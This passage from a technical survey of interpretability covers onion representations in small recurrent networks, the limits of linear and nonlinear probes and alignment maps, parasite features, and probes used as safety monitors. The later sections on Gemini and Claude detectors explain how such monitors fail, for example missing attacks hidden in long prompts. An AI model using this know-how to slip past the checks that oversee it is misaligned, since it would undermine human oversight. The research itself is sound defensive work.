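The strongest counterexample comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and whose only memory is a single activation vector. The networks read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then had to repeat them, receiving each token they produced as the next input. Networks with 48 to 1,024 coordinates all reached at least 95% accuracy.

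The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and recorded its position by magnitude. A GRU has gates that control how much of each new input enters the activation. In these networks the gates closed gradually, so later tokens entered at a smaller scale:

h ≈ s₁e(t₁) + s₂e(t₂) + s₃e(t₃) + …

Here e(t) is the vector for token t, and the scales s₁, s₂, s₃ decrease. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the tokens one at a time. The first token's term dominates the sum, so the output layer can recognise that token. The network then receives the token as input and subtracts its term, which leaves the second token's term as the largest.

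A simplified case shows why a linear probe fails. Suppose there are only two symbols, −1 and 1, and the network stores two of them as the single number x₁ + 0.4x₂:

| First symbol x₁ | Second symbol x₂ | Stored number |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The first symbol is the sign of the stored number. The second alternates between its two values as the number rises, so no single cut-off separates them. Each further symbol is stored at 0.4 times the scale of the one before and alternates about twice as often, so the ninth changes 511 times over the number's range. An MLP probe with one hidden layer would need about 510 units to read the ninth symbol, but reading each symbol in turn and subtracting its contribution takes only nine steps. These counts don't carry over to the real networks, which have more coordinates, but the same kind of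 difficulty arises for an MLP probe there.

Csordás and colleagues first looked for a linear code. They trained a rotation of the activation and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position in the sequence. If position 3 has its own coordinates, copying them from another sequence's activation should change only the third token that the GRU repeats. They also tried assigning coordinates to pairs of neighbouring tokens. To test the onion hypothesis, they replaced the token at position j by adding sⱼ(e(new) − e(old)) to the activation, where the scales sⱼ and symbol vectors e are learned.

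The table gives the success rates of these interventions and the accuracy of three probes (in percent). The onion probe repeatedly reads the largest token and subtracts it:

| Coordinates | Swap single tokens | Swap pairs | Onion edit | Linear probe | MLP probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 | 1 | 2 | 92 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 | 1 | 4 | 97 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 | 31 | 55 | 100 |
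| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 | 89 | 98 | 100 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Both linear interventions failed at 48 and 64 coordinates, as did the linear and MLP probes. The probes' accuracy must be measured on whole sequences, because guessing would get 3% of single tokens right. A linear probe could therefore read the first token correctly every time and still score close to zero.

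The onion edit also worked on the largest networks, which do give each position its own coordinates, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. The evidence also depends on the linear methods failing, and they could have failed because the methods themselves were flawed. Csordás and colleagues checked this by training GRUs that did not receive their own output while repeating. With 64 coordinates, these networks solved the task perfectly, swapping pairs worked 95% of the time, and a linear probe scored 89%. With 48 coordinates, swapping pairs worked only 18% of the time even in this control, so the evidence for an onion representation is stronger at 64.

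The control also complicates the explanation that small networks use onions because they lack room for a separate direction for every symbol at every position. A network with 64 coordinates can learn a linear code for this task. It seems to learn an onion only when it also receives its own output as input, which makes peeling possible.

### Is the onion really nonlinear?

An onion representation is still a sum of vectors. It is an extreme case of the gap Garg and colleagues describe between storing features as directions and reading them with linear probes. If the features are "symbol t at position j", with vectors sⱼe(t), the vectors for one symbol at different positions differ only in length, so a linear probe can't separate them. The onion therefore refutes the linear representation hypothesis only if "linear" means that a linear probe can read the feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis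 Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* describes a code that avoids this problem. Each position j has its own vector rⱼ, and the network stores the sum of the matrices e(tⱼ)rⱼᵀ. If the position vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can recover the token at any position. Codes of this form fit the activations of recurrent networks with 256 coordinates that copied or reversed six numbers. When the fitted activations replaced the original ones, the networks' output was still correct 99.97% of the time. In the simplified onion, the position vectors are single numbers such as 1 and 0.4, which can't be linearly independent.

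### Candidates in large language models

Nobody seems to have found an equally clear case in a large language model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis, that every feature has its own separate direction, "almost certainly false" for transformers. Circles and helices are evidence against that hypothesis, but linear probes can read their coordinates.

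Facts about rare pairs of names are a more promising candidate. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues fitted linear maps in GPT-J and OLMo 7B from the activation for a subject to the activation for a related object. The maps worked for relations whose members often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but not for companies and their CEOs. Earlier work had found the same contrast even though the model had learned both relations well. But the linear map may fail for companies because their activations only identify the company, and later layers retrieve the CEO.

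*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) probed language models for an opponent's type in repeated games. The linear probe did worse when the inference needed more steps. A probe with two hidden layers declined in the same way, so nonlinear encoding does not seem to explain the decline.

Onion representations may also be less useful to transformers, which can use attention to access each earlier token and so don't have to store a whole sequence in one activation. Csordás and colleagues still suspect that large models could learn them, because these models have to fit a huge number of features into each activation. They also point out that most methods for finding features can only find linear ones, so the lack of nonlinear examples is weak evidence that none exist.

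### Why linear codes might be common

One explanation starts from the output layer. If h is the final activation and u(y) is the output vector for token y, the softmax gives

log [P(king) / P(queen)] = h·(u(king) − u(queen))

because the denominators cancel. The model's preference between two next tokens is therefore always a linear function of h. If the odds of "king" against "queen" matched those of "man" against "woman" in every context, and the activations spanned the whole space, then u(king) − u(queen) would have to equal u(man) − u(woman). Both pairs would share one direction for gender.

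Real text doesn't meet this condition, since a sentence about chess changes the odds for one pair but not the other. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the condition stringent and argues that gradient descent favours shared directions even when the condition isn't met. Its theorem assumes that the activations are fixed and only the output vectors are trained. Lee, Canby and colleagues point out that theories of this kind cover only the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

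*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (February 2026) extends the argument to earlier layers. It assumes that each layer adds its output to a running sum, that attention passes information on through linear maps, and that the output layer is linear. Under these assumptions, its theorem states that any "communicable" feature occupies the same subspace in every context. The short proof is that if the feature's value depends only on w·h, two activations with the same w·h can differ only in directions that don't affect its value.

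But the definition of "communicable" already requires that a linear map can recover the feature. The theorem therefore shows that a linearly decodable feature has a fixed place in the activation. It doesn't show that features must be linearly decodable, and it doesn't cover feed-forward networks, whose nonlinear units can combine several linear readings.

The paper's experiment is more informative. It trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. In some runs, the MLP gave the right answer about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right about 20% of the time. In runs where the network arranged its numbers in a circle, the linear probe also succeeded. A transformer can therefore learn a task without making the answer linearly decodable, unless its architecture requires it. However, the MLP may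 have done the last part of the division itself.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, published in July, follow a concept's direction during training. Suppose a network sees squares and circles in red and blue. The difference between the average activations for squares and circles gives one shape direction for red objects and another for blue ones. If s and c are 1 or −1 for the two shapes and the two colours, we can write each group's average activation as

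m + sS + cC + scX

where m is the overall average and S, C and X are vectors. The shape direction is then proportional to S + X for red objects and to S − X for blue ones. If S and X are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is

α = (‖S‖² − ‖X‖²) / (‖S‖² + ‖X‖²)

When X is zero, α is 1 and both colours share one shape direction. When S is zero, α is −1 and shape is an XOR label, like disc colour in Othello-GPT, which no linear probe can read from the averages. When neither is zero, a linear probe along S can still read the shape, but a probe trained only on red objects may fail on blue ones. If a probe trained on red objects misclassifies 2% of blue objects when α is 1, it would misclassify 15% when α is 0.5 and 50% when α is 0, given the same spread and separation of the blue activations.

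In a network with no nonlinear units, Yang, Saxe and Latham find that training ends at

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ is the strength of the XOR part relative to the shape part in the inputs, and ν_y is the same ratio in the targets. If the network has to report shape and colour separately, ν_y is zero and α reaches 1. If νₓ is 1 and ν_y is 1/4, α ends at only 1/3. The derivation assumes two yes-or-no concepts, symmetric data, and an output layer that is always at its best setting for the current activations.

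They also analyse infinitely wide networks with nonlinear units and prove that applying ReLU makes the shape directions less aligned. They find the same effect in the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3, where removing the nonlinearity helps linear probes transfer to new conditions. In this account, the degree to which a concept has a single direction depends on the data and the task.

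These theories are compatible with onion representations. The GRUs of Csordás and colleagues also had a linear output layer, but it only had to read the next token to be output. By the time each token was due, the network had subtracted the tokens stored at larger magnitudes, so the output layer could read the one it needed.

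## Can interventions settle which probe to trust?

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads, but an intervention might. If we change the part of an activation that a probe reads and the output changes as predicted, the network seems to depend on that information. The edits to Othello-GPT's board passed this test with both the MLP colour probe and the linear ownership probe, so the test didn't settle which to trust. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that intervening involves much the same choice between simple and expressive methods as probing.

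### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers often test whether an algorithm explains a network by checking whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm does. This approach is called causal abstraction.

Suppose a network reads four numbers and must answer yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One possible algorithm computes a variable u, which is 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and a variable v for the second pair in the same way. It answers yes if u = v. We run it on two inputs:

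| Input | Numbers | u | v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3, 3, 5, 8 | 1 | −1 | no |
| Source | 2, 7, 4, 4 | −1 | 1 | no |

If we run the algorithm on the base but give u its value from the source, both variables are −1 and the answer becomes yes. If the network works like this algorithm, we should be able to get the same effect with an interchange intervention, which copies some part of the network's activation from the source to the base.

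The right part need not be a single coordinate. Suppose the network stores h = (u + v, u − v) and answers yes when the first coordinate isn't zero. The base activation is then (0, 2) and the source activation is (0, −2). Copying either coordinate leaves the answer at no. But we can first re-express the activation with an alignment map, which is an invertible function φ:

φ(h) = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ − h₂)/2) = (u, v)

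This turns the base into (1, −1) and the source into (−1, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (−1, −1). φ⁻¹ maps this back to the activation (−2, 0), and the network outputs yes. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing scores about 50%.

Researchers usually have to train the map. In distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and colleagues, they decide in advance which coordinates of φ(h) stand for each variable. They then freeze the network and train φ until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. Each coordinate of φ(h) is a function of the activation, so an alignment map contains a probe, but it also determines how to write a new value back. The map can be as simple as a rotation or as complex as a deep network.

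### With no limit on the map, every algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. They make five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer without a tie.
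4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input when nobody intervenes.

The second assumption is the one that made mutual information the same at every layer. Here, it lets us build a map under which the four-number network appears to use u, even if the network solves its task in an entirely different way.

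There are far more real numbers than inputs, so the map in this construction can give every input its own value in every coordinate of φ(h). Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, which is enough to work out u. For example, if the input is 3, 3, 5, 8, then u is 1.

Copying a coordinate from the source to the base creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. The copied coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base, so together they determine the algorithm's answer after the swap. The inverse map can send this combination to any activation that isn't already in use, so we choose one for which the network gives that answer. Such an activation is always available. If one activation produces an answer without a tie, all activations close enough to it produce the same answer, and these outnumber the combinations we need to place. The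 full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

The resulting map is an enormous lookup table. It identifies the two inputs, finds the algorithm's answer and picks an activation that makes the network output that answer. As with an overly powerful probe, the computation happens outside the network. The proof also treats activations as numbers with unlimited digits. Real computers round them, so an actual network has much less room for such a table.

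### Matches on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training could find it or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from rotations to reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

The first experiment used a version of the matching task in which each of the four items was a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units and was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, the fit to the algorithm that computes both u and v was good in the early layers but much worse in the third. With nonlinear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in all three layers. Whether the network appears to keep the two comparisons separate in the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map. The most complex map exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights.

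One algorithm, which copies the first item and leaves all the comparisons to the final step, stayed near 50% accuracy with every map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on 1,280,000 swaps, it didn't exceed 55% even on those swaps. When they trained it on only 1,000, it got over 99% of them right. The map apparently had enough capacity to memorise a small table but not the one in the proof.

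The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical input, two friends called Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learned this task.

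Nonlinear maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes. They also fitted it, less accurately, to the fully trained 31-million-parameter and 70-million-parameter models, even though neither can do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these results because it assumes a network that solves the task. The results are possible because the accuracy measure counts only answers given after a swap, so the map can produce answers that the model wouldn't give by itself.

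The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from before training until the end, so its accuracy didn't show when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only by the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

This is some evidence for trusting linear maps. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to read it that way but could not justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

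A follow-up experiment separated trained from untrained models more clearly. The main experiment used new sentences for testing, but the names in them had appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested on new names, even the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model had probably memorised names, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes memorised the random tag of each word.

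Testing on new names is therefore useful, but it only catches memorisation. If a model represents who came first and who is giving, a nonlinear map could combine the two by a rule that works for any name. The map would pass the test even if the model itself never combined them.

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another form, such as the onion representations in small recurrent networks, but if they allow any map, a perfect fit is uninformative. Between these extremes, they have no principled way to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity.

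### How a linear map can join unrelated directions

The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, but they can still mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how a linear map can read one direction in the activation and write to an unrelated one. They call the result a parasite feature.

Their example is a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are". No competent language model follows this rule, so no alignment map should make a model appear to follow it.

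If the map is an invertible matrix Φ and we copy the first coordinate of Φh from source to base, the new activation is

h_new = h_base + [r·(h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the first row of Φ and w is the first column of Φ⁻¹. The map reads along r and writes along w. These can be different directions, as long as r·w = 1.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and it has no effect on the verb. The second controls the verb, which is plural if the coordinate is positive and singular if it is negative. All our subjects are singular, so "man" gives (−1, −1) and "woman" gives (1, −1). With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the swaps have these effects:

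| Base | Source | New activation | Verb | Verb under the invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (1, 1) | plural | plural |
| woman | man | (−1, −3) | singular | singular |
| man | man | (−1, −1) | singular | singular |
| woman | woman | (1, −1) | singular | plural |

The network never uses gender to determine the verb. But when the two subjects differ in gender, the map adds that difference to the coordinate for number, so gender seems to control the verb.

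Sutter and colleagues state a theorem that such a linear map exists whenever three conditions hold. One direction must separate the two groups of inputs, another must steer the output, and each group must be compact enough that swaps within it don't change the output by accident. The last row of the table shows that the network must also give the algorithm's answers without an intervention, a condition they don't list. This is necessary because copying an activation into itself changes nothing. Llama 3.1 8B meets this condition in their addition experiment. In their agreement experiment, they required only that swaps between subjects of the same gender leave the output unchanged.

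Rotations are less prone to parasite features because they read and write along the same direction, so they can't amplify a small difference. In the example, a rotation with r = w = (1, 1)/√2 would move the second coordinate only from −1 to 0, which isn't enough for a plural verb. If the gender coordinate were −3 or 3, the same rotation would move the second coordinate to 2. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features, under stricter conditions.

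### Agreement and addition

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more expressive than rotations. Each map rotated the whole activation and then applied an invertible linear map to two of its coordinates.

These maps made the invented agreement rule appear to hold in Pythia-1b, with a stronger effect than rotations. In Qwen2-1.5b, at the best layer for each kind of map, swapping the subject's gender raised the odds of the predicted verb form by a factor of about 17 with the new maps and 8 with rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was about 12 with either kind, so rotations may have been enough to find a parasite feature there.

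The addition experiment is more worrying, because researchers actually hold the hypothesis it tests. A model that adds two-digit numbers might compute a variable that is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise, then add it to the tens. If we take 27 + 64 as the base and copy in this variable from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, even though the model gets over 99% of such sums right.

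With the slightly more expressive maps, the swaps at layer 20 gave the predicted answer at least 96.6% of the time. Despite this, three further checks suggest that the model does not represent the carry as the algorithm does.

First, the researchers changed the rule so that the carry was worth a number other than 10. If it were worth 7, for instance, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 84. For every number from 1 to 9, they could train a map that gave the predicted answers at least 96.6% of the time, though nobody thinks Llama adds by all of these rules.

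They also removed the two-dimensional plane that the map had found for the original rule. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1%. If the model had read its carry from the map's plane, removing that plane should have made it get many sums wrong. This evidence isn't conclusive, since language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

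The last check was to move activations around the plane and record how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer. For genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. The map needed to transform the activations less in that case, because the same direction distinguished the inputs and controlled the output.

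These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama, because the model could store one nonlinearly, as Sutter and colleagues note. They also don't define exactly when two directions are causally unrelated. In the agreement example, we know the directions are unrelated because we know English grammar, but with a variable we understand less well, we might not notice the mistake.

According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that an intervention could read a direction with no effect on the output and write to one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also include directions with no effect downstream. The argument about parasite features doesn't depend on who was right in that dispute, because the model may normally use both directions for separate purposes.

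### Nonlinear methods in the 2025 shared task

A public competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, compared methods for finding variables by their interchange-intervention accuracy. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report two nonlinear entries, both from the same team. One added a tanh function, which squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1, to distributed alignment search. The other added an MLP, but only while training the map. These are their average accuracies over layers (in percent, with a dash where the team made no entry):

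| Variable | Model | Baseline | With tanh | With MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Position of the right answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | – | 81 |
| Position of the right answer | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| Right answer's letter | Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | – | 95 |
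| Right answer's letter | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 86 | 90 | 89 |
| Carry in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 53 | – |

The gains were large for facts about cities, where the intervention has to change one attribute without disturbing the others. They were small for multiple-choice questions, and there were none for the carry. The MLP did no better than the much simpler tanh on cities, so its extra expressiveness seems to have added little there. The MLP was active only in training, so its gains may also come from a better-trained map. They therefore aren't good evidence that the models store these variables nonlinearly.

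Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive method may itself learn the variable, and they call for more controls. The carry shows why a leaderboard needs these controls. The baseline's best layer reached 65%, and a map like those in *Parasite Features* would probably have beaten it by a wide margin, even though the model doesn't appear to use the carry.

### What an intervention can rule out

Interventions narrow the choice of probe most when researchers decide what to change before they look at the output. The Othello probes were trained only to predict the board, so the network's moves after an edit tested them independently. Distributed alignment search trains its map on the effects of the swaps, so a high score partly reflects that training. Testing on new swaps helps but isn't enough, because the maps for the carry passed that test.

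A trained map is more credible if it doesn't work on an untrained copy of the network and if an equally expressive map can't make the network follow an absurd rule. Even rotations don't always pass these tests, as GPT-2 Medium's invented verb agreement suggests, but they leave the map less room to compute the variable itself. If only a more complex map fits, the network may store the variable nonlinearly or the map may be computing it, and swap accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

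## Which probe works best as a detector?

When the goal is to detect something, it matters much less whether the probe or the network did the computation. AI companies use probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, and researchers use them to flag false answers. If an MLP probe catches more of these by combining features that the network never combined, that is an advantage. The important measures are how well the detector works on kinds of input missing from its training data, how often it raises false alarms, and how much it costs to run.

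By these standards, no family of probes is best everywhere. Nonlinear probes often beat linear ones by a small margin, but the training data and how a probe combines its scores across tokens can matter much more.

### False alarms and cost

A detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the recall (the share of harmful inputs flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged). If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still do badly at the very low false-alarm rates that companies need.

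Probes are attractive mainly because they require little extra computation. They reuse activations that the monitored model has already computed, while one alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with almost no additional computation. Retraining the model's last layer as a detector worked even better, outperforming separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

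### From token scores to one decision

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed on Gemini. A prompt has one activation per token, but the detector has to give a single score for the whole prompt. The probes differ in how they do this:

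| Probe | Score for a prompt of n tokens |
|---|---|
| Linear | (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ |
| MLP | (1/n) Σⱼ MLP(hⱼ) |
| Attention | Σₖ [ Σⱼ exp(qₖ·yⱼ)(vₖ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₖ·yⱼ) ] |
| MultiMax | Σₖ maxⱼ (vₖ·yⱼ) |

Here hⱼ is the activation at token j, and yⱼ is the output of a small MLP applied to hⱼ. w, qₖ and vₖ are learned vectors, and k indexes the probe's heads, usually ten. Each head of an attention probe averages its token scores using weights that depend on the activations. MultiMax uses each head's highest token score instead.

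These methods behave very differently on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. Suppose also that an attention probe with one head gives each harmful token e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The prompt's score is then:

| Way of combining | 200 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 4.96 | −0.90 |
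| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With a threshold of zero, all three catch the request in the short prompt, but only the maximum catches it in the long one. In the long prompt, the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones even in the attention probe. The maximum is instead prone to false positives on long prompts, because every additional token is another chance for a harmless prompt to get a high score.

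Kramár and colleagues found both problems in practice. They trained most of their probes only on prompts that weren't very long, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. These are some of their results (in percent):

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 6.18 |
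| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention | 3.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 2.64 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 2.04 |

Their results table has no row for the plain MLP probe. Rolling attention, the probe they selected for further experiments, takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. This avoids most of the dilution without relying on a single token.

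The two linear probes provide the clearest evidence that combining the token scores was a main difficulty. Both use the same method to train w, but the second computes a moving average of the token scores, eⱼ = 0.5(w·hⱼ) + 0.5eⱼ₋₁, and takes its highest value. This reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, so a linear probe could detect attacks in long prompts, but it also flagged many more harmless prompts.

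Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, which shows that the probe was expressive enough, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. Both designs they selected used something like MultiMax, and the final one had an error of 2.53%, not significantly different from rolling attention's.

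The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, and the ranking depends on the weights. According to the paper, a false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. But the reported errors match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. If the weight were 5 and the detections stayed the same, the linear probe would have a higher error with the plain average (12.3%) than with the moving average (8.5%), the reverse of the reported order. MultiMax (7.0%) would also move slightly ahead of attention (7.3%). Rolling attention would still beat all four, at 4.2%.

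The comparison may be unfair to linear probes. Kramár and colleagues also used their training set-up on public datasets, with activations from Gemma-2 9B, and their linear probe had a median AUROC of only 0.81. Logistic regression, which is a linear probe too, had reached about 0.95 in earlier work. They attribute the low score to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Attention probes reached about 0.98, so their advantage over logistic regression on these datasets was about 0.03.

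### Using the expensive check only when needed

A cascade applies a cheap detector to every prompt and an expensive one only to unclear cases. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which a probe accepts prompts that score below one threshold, flags those that score above a higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about 1/50 as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash, although the error bars were wide.

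*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic designed to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cascade's first stage is a linear probe that reads the activations of all layers and scores every token while Claude writes its answer.

Training such a probe is difficult because each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening, but only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the opening, because the same activations occur once with each label. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z̄ₜ at each token t. They then weight each token's loss by

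exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ᵢ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens i in the exchange and they set τ to 1. If the smoothed score is −4 in the opening and 3 in the harmful part, a token in the opening has only e⁻⁷, or about 0.001, times the weight of a harmful one. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no effect on its loss. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts the most emphasis on the tokens likeliest to cause a false alarm.

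Each change improved the probe, and it worked best with both. Using fewer layers made it worse. Of about 7,000 recorded attempts to get harmful information, about 1.4% succeeded against the probe that read every layer. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat one about a third of that size, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

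The production system sends an exchange to the Haiku classifier if the probe's score is high enough, then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic for a month, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. It needed about 40 times less computation than a single classifier that reads every exchange. Kramár and colleagues didn't test probes that read every layer, so it is unclear whether this linear probe would beat their nonlinear ones.

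### Polynomials that stop early

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, put a whole cascade inside one probe. Their truncated polynomial classifier is a restricted form of the polynomial probes discussed earlier. If h is the average activation over a prompt's tokens, its score up to degree n is

sₙ(h) = w·h + c + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to n and r from 1 to 64. Each term of degree k is the k-th power of a linear score. The highest degree they used in their main experiments was 5.

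Oldfield and colleagues train the linear part first and freeze it. They then add the squares and train only the new weights. They freeze those, add the cubes, and so on. The probe therefore works as a classifier at whichever degree it stops.

After each degree, the detector converts the score to a probability and decides whether to stop. Suppose it stops when the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9. If a prompt has a probability of 0.97 after the linear part, the detector stops there. If the probability is 0.60, it adds the squares, and stops if they raise the probability to 0.93. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the linear part has 4,097 adjustable numbers and each higher degree adds 262,208, so stopping early avoids most of the computation. In the paper's experiments, the cascade often performed about as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more numbers per prompt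 than a linear probe.

The gains over simpler probes were small. The table gives results on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The measure is F1, which balances recall against the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful (in percent):

| Model | Linear | Quadratic | MLP | Truncated polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
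| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe by at most 1.4 points and the MLP by at most 0.7. Oldfield and colleagues also report accuracy gains of up to 10% over linear probes and 6% over MLPs, but these are the best cases for particular kinds of harmful prompt on certain models. The plain quadratic probe did slightly better than the polynomial probe on Llama.

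These differences are all small compared with the drop in F1 from validation to test data, which was between 9 and 13 points for every probe in the table. On Gemma, for example, the linear probe fell from 97.8% to 88.0% and the polynomial probe from 98.3% to 88.9%. Adding terms to a probe did little to reduce the drop.

### Very few and very many harmful examples

Researchers may have only a few examples of a rare behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that added 1,750 negative examples for spam and 340 for dishonesty.

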